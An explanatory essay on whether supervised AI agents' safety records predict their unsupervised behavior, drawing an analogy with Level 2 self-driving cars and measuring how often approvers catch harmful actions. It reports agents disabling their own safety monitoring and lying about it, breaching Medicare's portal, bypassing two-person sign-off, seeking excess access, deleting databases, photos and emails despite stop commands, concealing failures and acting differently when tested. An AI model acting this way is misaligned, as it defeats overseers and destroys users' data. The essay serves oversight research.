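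If users at work also caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, removing their approvals would increase the number that run by about 16%:

1 / (1 − 0.136) ≈ 1.16

With supervision that poor, supervised sessions would have nearly the same record as unsupervised ones. That may not be true of chat, because a user usually has to read an answer to use it, and may have to copy a command by hand before it can run. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people examine a proposal more closely when they asked to see it.

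Many agent sessions have little supervision of this kind anyway. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned approvals off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals off.

### What intervention rates leave out

Some people let an agent work and step in only when they see a problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users were still monitoring the agent, but in a different way.

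Most of these interventions seem to have had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply technical information or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Preventing harm was not among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented it.

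In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's customers, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions, and the percentages don't show how many of them a person had checked. Claude made the classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see whether customers had further checks in their own systems.

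Other developers publish figures on how much help their agents need. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The share was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

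These figures, read as intervention rates, suggest that people helped with about seven in eight code changes at Google DeepMind, and that up to 54% of the OpenAI tasks either needed help or failed. People may also have checked the remaining code changes, since Google's developers review AI-generated code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*.

Like a count of drivers' takeovers, these figures don't show what the human prevented. An engineer who renames a few confusing variables contributes to a code change but prevents no harm. An agent that speeds up a program by removing a security check may finish its task unaided and count as a success. As agents improve, the share of work they complete alone could rise quickly while the number of dangerous actions per task stays the same.

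Developers could make the figures more useful as safety evidence by recording why each person intervened and checking a sample of tasks in which nobody did.

### Incidents with deployed agents

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks the agents carried out in the same period. The total leaves out any cases OpenAI didn't notice or publish, and it doesn't show how often a person had a chance to stop the agent.

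In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Either nobody reviewed the agent's decision before it took effect, or a reviewer failed to stop it.

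People had been using ChatGPT for more than three years by then, but those conversations could not have shown how often an agent would enter someone else's system.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, which the people instructing them had not agreed to. One of the agents then falsely denied having done it. A chat assistant that misunderstood in the same way would have proposed the change in writing, and an employee could have said no.

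Anthropic describes three incidents at its own offices in which the automated check did the job of that employee. In the first, Claude tried to publish a report on a public site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In the second, it tried to shut down processes on about two thousand parts of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed training work in progress. In the third, it responded to a request for read-only access to billing by seeking full administrative control. Anthropic chose these examples to illustrate the check's value, so they don't show how often the check fails.

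A person's approval didn't always prevent harm either. In May and June, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all use, and a model graded the harm. Users chose which mode to use, so the difference may partly reflect the tasks they gave the agent.

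## Where the comparison between cars and AI agents holds and where it fails

Several writers have compared AI agents with self-driving cars, mostly to classify agents or to decide who is liable for them. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted SAE's driving levels to agents in 2025. Tessl, a software company, places Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex at Level 2. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car is autonomous enough, and the European think tank interface proposes the same for agents, using the act as a model.

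In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) tested agents in simulated email, calendar, document and messaging services. They argue that such tests should do for agents what closed test courses do for vehicles. They suggest "graduated licensing", which would allow agents to do more kinds of work as they pass each stage. This proposal leaves open how much a record of safe supervised use should count towards the license.

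### What cars and agents have in common

With both cars and AI agents, people stop some failures before anyone counts them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 695 incidents from two public databases and notes that failures caught inside organizations rarely appear there. One case is a fatal 2016 Tesla crash. The driver had used Autopilot for months and posted videos praising it. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his last trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. Wang and colleagues list a long uneventful record among the things people wrongly treat as a safeguard, for agents as well as cars.

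An agent's record with human supervision is close to what it would be without it only if people stop few of the agent's mistakes. Anthropic's testers rejected fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, which suggests that people do stop few. But a company would have to measure how often its own users catch mistakes before relying on this argument.

Users of FSD and AI agents also choose where to use them. An owner may switch FSD off in a storm, and a company may keep its agent away from the payroll. Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of its business customers' tool calls. Programmers can catch mistakes with tests and undo them by restoring saved versions, so a good record in software engineering is weak evidence of how agents would perform in hospitals or banks.

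However, drivers tend to take over when the driving gets difficult, whereas people seem to supervise agents less closely on difficult work. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. An agent's record may therefore contain more hard, unsupervised work than FSD's, which would make it more informative about such work.

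The software in both cars and AI agents changes while evidence about its safety is still being gathered. When Anthropic published a comparison of Claude Code and Codex in August 2026, it noted that OpenAI had updated Codex's automated reviewer the week before, which could change the results. An agent's behavior can also change a great deal while its model stays the same. Li and colleagues first gave six models access to the simulated services without instructions for using them. The models completed at most 8% of ordinary tasks and took a harmful action in at most 4% of safety tests. With documentation and a page of general rules, they completed 39% to 63% of the tasks and took a harmful action in 7% to 23% of the safety tests.

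Li and colleagues conclude that the agents without instructions were "safe only because they cannot act". The safety tests were designed to provoke violations, so the rates don't describe everyday work. But a company that improved its agent's instructions could likewise see its first violations. Agents do have the advantage that a developer can test a new version on thousands of old tasks overnight. This works well for tasks that stay inside a computer, but less well for those that depend on how a customer answers an email.

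For both cars and AI agents, it takes more miles or actions to measure the rate of rare, severe harms than of common ones. If none of the roughly 8,000 irreversible actions in Anthropic's sample caused serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,700, by the rule of three. At that rate, an agent that took 50 irreversible actions a day would cause serious harm about once every two months.

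Developers can shorten the wait by simulating dangerous situations, but they can only simulate the ones they think of. Gavran argues in *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test* that AI drivers and AI programmers both have to prove more than people do because they fail in unfamiliar ways. A human learner can pass after a short drive because the examiner knows roughly what mistakes to expect.

### Why chat is weaker evidence than supervised driving

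FSD turns left across traffic the same way whether or not a driver is watching. A chat assistant only writes, while an agent has to find the right file, notice that a command has failed and decide when to stop. A chat record may contain few examples of any of these. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, to tidy a desktop. The user couldn't see which files the agent was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

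*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) similarly distinguishes search engines, whose results a user evaluates, from agents, whose actions a user has to authorize. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, Narayanan suggests that tools that research and write reports have been more useful than agents that shop because their errors are less serious. A bad purchase costs the user money immediately, whereas a reader can ignore a bad paragraph.

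The best reply is that producing text is sometimes almost the same as acting. A chat assistant can suggest the same command that an agent would run, and some people paste commands without reading them. Safety training in chat has also carried over to tool use in several experiments, though unevenly. Chat behavior is therefore some evidence of what a model knows and is inclined to do, and it's better evidence for single commands than for long tasks.

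A car also logs a takeover, while a reader who rejects a chat answer usually leaves no record. Agents are more like cars in this respect, because their sessions can be recorded. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) uses recorded sessions of programming agents in which reviewers later labeled the errors. In one session, the agent looked for a script in the wrong place although its search had already found the right location. It later reported that a login step was missing from a file, although it had read that step. The reviewers could identify both errors because the log showed what the agent had seen as well as what it did next.

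A crash is also easier to define than harm from text or from an agent, since an airbag either fires or doesn't. OpenAI's Operator agent, told to find cheap eggs, bought a dozen for about $31 without checking with the user. Users might disagree about whether that was harm or good service. Regulators also know roughly how often human drivers crash, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human baseline, so nobody knows how often a person would take a harmful action in the same tests.

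The incident databases don't fill this gap. Wang and colleagues point out that neither database records how autonomously the agent was running, how many actions it had taken since a person last had input, or whether anyone could undo the result. Companies could still agree to count a few clear events, such as a lost database or a payment to the wrong account, and compare how often agents and their own staff cause them. That would be a reasonable start, but it would leave out most of the harm that bad advice can do.

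Language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, but there is no obvious reason for driving software to steer differently when the driver is watching the road. This undermines the prediction from supervised use more directly than a low catch rate does. The equation for the unsupervised rate, U = S − t + cf, assumes the software fails equally often with and without a supervisor. If a model proposes fewer harmful actions when it detects that someone will probably read them, even a complete record of refusals would understate the danger. Mitchell and colleagues cite recent work in which agents concealed their failures, for example by fabricating files, and add that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could keep problems there. They also warn that companies may train agents on users' approvals, which would reward any action a tired user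 approves.

However, many failures don't depend on whether anyone is watching. An agent that confuses two folders will probably do so either way. When Anthropic introduced its automated check, it wrote that it was not seeing agents pursue goals of their own in practice at the time. A developer can test whether an agent behaves differently when watched by giving it the same task with and without signs that a person will review its work, though the agent may recognize that as a test too.

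### What makes agents easier to check

An AI agent can stop and wait for permission, which a car in traffic can't do. Before it deletes a folder, for example, it can leave a request on the screen until the user responds. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes steps that only read information, which may not need confirmation, from steps that change something, which may. A person who sees a change only after it has been made has little control over it, even if the company describes that person as "in the loop".

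Understanding AI's 2025 newsletter article *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* makes the optimistic case. A company can run an agent on a separate virtual computer with only the files it needs, then delete that copy and start again if the work is bad. If the work looks good, an experienced programmer reviews it, automated tests check it, and the company can release it to 1% of users before everyone else. The company can also quickly restore the old code from a saved version, whereas nobody can undo a car's left turn.

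These protections work only where someone has set them up. An agent that doesn't ask first can leave its user with as little time to step in as a driver has. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which people could see a failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of them involved highly autonomous agents. In one, a programming agent deleted a company's main database and all its backups in about nine seconds. In another, an agent began deleting a Meta employee's email and ignored her commands to stop. By the time she reached her computer and shut it down, more than 200 emails were gone.

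People also give up the protections. The Understanding AI writer grew annoyed with Claude Code's requests for permission, often didn't understand them, and began giving it blanket permission for common commands. A reader objected that confinement fails once an agent can break out, and that approval fails once it can persuade people to accept its plans. This objection matters more for future agents than for mistakes like a misplaced deletion command, but the OpenAI agent that breached the Medicare portal shows that an agent's effects don't always stay where its developer wants them.

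Other software can do part of the checking. Anthropic's automated check did far better than its testers on the planted commands, but in an earlier evaluation it missed 17% of 52 real agent actions at Anthropic that employees had refused or someone had later flagged. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the check is "arguably a regression". The check might also miss Willison's example, a malicious software package whose installation looks like a routine step before running tests.

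Both cars and AI agents can have a second automated system that stops dangerous actions, such as automatic emergency braking in cars. This system can stay in place when the human supervisor leaves. If software stops most of an agent's dangerous actions, the supervised record measures how the agent and the software perform together, and the two can keep running unattended. An estimate of their unattended failure rate therefore only has to add back the failures that people stopped.

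Measuring how many failures people stop is also easier with AI agents than with cars. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether its overseer notices, much as Anthropic did with its testers. A carmaker can't test its customers this way, because it would have to do something like make a car swerve towards a lorry to see whether the driver reacts.

### The closer match to Level 2

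Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Like SAE, they treat the level as the designer's decision, separate from ability. The term "approver" is misleading here, because an approver has to step in only when the agent meets an obstacle it can't resolve alone, which is much less work than approving every action.

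That more closely supervised agent is the better counterpart to a Level 2 car. It carries out the actions itself, its user is supposed to check each one, and its log can record which ones the user refused. Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the key to safety at Level 2 is making sure the supervisor can intervene effectively, and the same is true of this agent.

A car keeps going if the driver does nothing, whereas an agent that asks for approval stops and waits. This should make the agent safer, but people who approve 97% of requests may click almost as automatically as a driver lets the car continue. A user who turns approvals off and watches the screen is more like a driver, because the agent keeps going unless the user steps in. But the product doesn't require the user to keep watching, so a log of these sessions mixes supervised and unsupervised actions without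 marking which are which.

Even in sessions with approvals on, an agent can take some actions without approval. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking. At Amazon, a programming agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's access, bypassed a rule that two people must sign off on changes, and took a service offline for about 13 hours. An approval record is useful as evidence only if it shows which actions a person approved.

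Plain chat is more like a navigation app. The app may direct a driver the wrong way down a one-way street, but the driver steers and can ignore it. Billions of safe miles with navigation apps would not show that the apps could drive. The comparison slightly understates the value of chat as evidence, since a navigation app contains no driving software, while the model behind a chat assistant may also run the agent. Even so, the chat record covers only the model's advice, not what it would do when acting on its own.

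### A million approved actions

Suppose the users of an invented agent approve 1 million actions, of which 20 cause harm. They also refuse 30,000 proposals. Reviewers examine those and find that 400 would have caused harm. If none of the harms came from the users' own interference, then S = 20, t = 0 and cf = 400, all per million approved actions:

U = 20 − 0 + 400 = 420

Without approvals, the agent would cause harm 21 times as often. (Counting the refused proposals in the total would lower both rates by about 3%.) If users could have stopped all 20 harms, their catch rate was 400 out of 420, or 95%.

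We could not have learned this from the 20 harms alone. If the users had caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, they would have refused about three harmful actions and let through the 20 that caused harm, and U would be about 23. We need the log of refusals to tell an agent that is nearly as safe without supervision from one that is far more dangerous without it.

The result depends on several assumptions that a company would need to check.

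| Change to the example | Harms per million actions without approval |
|---|---|
| None | 420 |
| Five of the 20 harms happened because a user refused a necessary action | 415 |
| The agent kept retrying, so users refused each harmful action four times on average | 120 |
| The agent attempts twice as many harmful actions when nobody reviews them | 840 |
| An automated check replaces the users and blocks 89% of harmful actions | 46 |

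*The last two rows assume that all 20 harms came from harmful actions that users approved.*

An AI agent can retry an action after a person refuses it, which has no close equivalent in driving. An agent that asks four times to delete the same database would have deleted it only once if nobody had refused, so counting every refusal as a separate harm exaggerates the danger. A reviewer can often find out what would have happened by restoring a copy of the system as it was when the agent asked and letting the agent continue. For work on files, the reviewer doesn't have to model how other people would have reacted, which was the weak point in Waymo's simulations.

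Reviewers don't need to examine all 30,000 refusals either. If they found 40 harmful ones in a random sample of 3,000, they would still estimate 400 in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 290 to 540. U would then be between about 310 and 560, which is precise enough to show that removing the users would be a bad idea.

Now suppose that a chat assistant gives 1 million answers. The log contains the questions and answers, but most of the harm happens after the reader has left, so S is unknown. Readers reject bad answers without saying so, so cf is unknown too. The log also doesn't record *t*, which here would be the harm done by readers who misapplied good advice.

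Complaints don't solve the problem, because we don't know what share of people who spot a dangerous mistake write back to report it. Forty such reports could mean that 400 people spotted one, if one in ten writes back, or 40,000, if one in a thousand does.

The company could ask experts to read a sample of the answers. They might find 420 dangerous ones per million, the same number as in the agent example, but this would not be an unsupervised harm rate, because a chat assistant's answers have no effect unless someone reads them. The model could do harm without a reader only if someone connected it to tools. It would then be choosing actions and responding to their results, and the chat log contains no examples of that.
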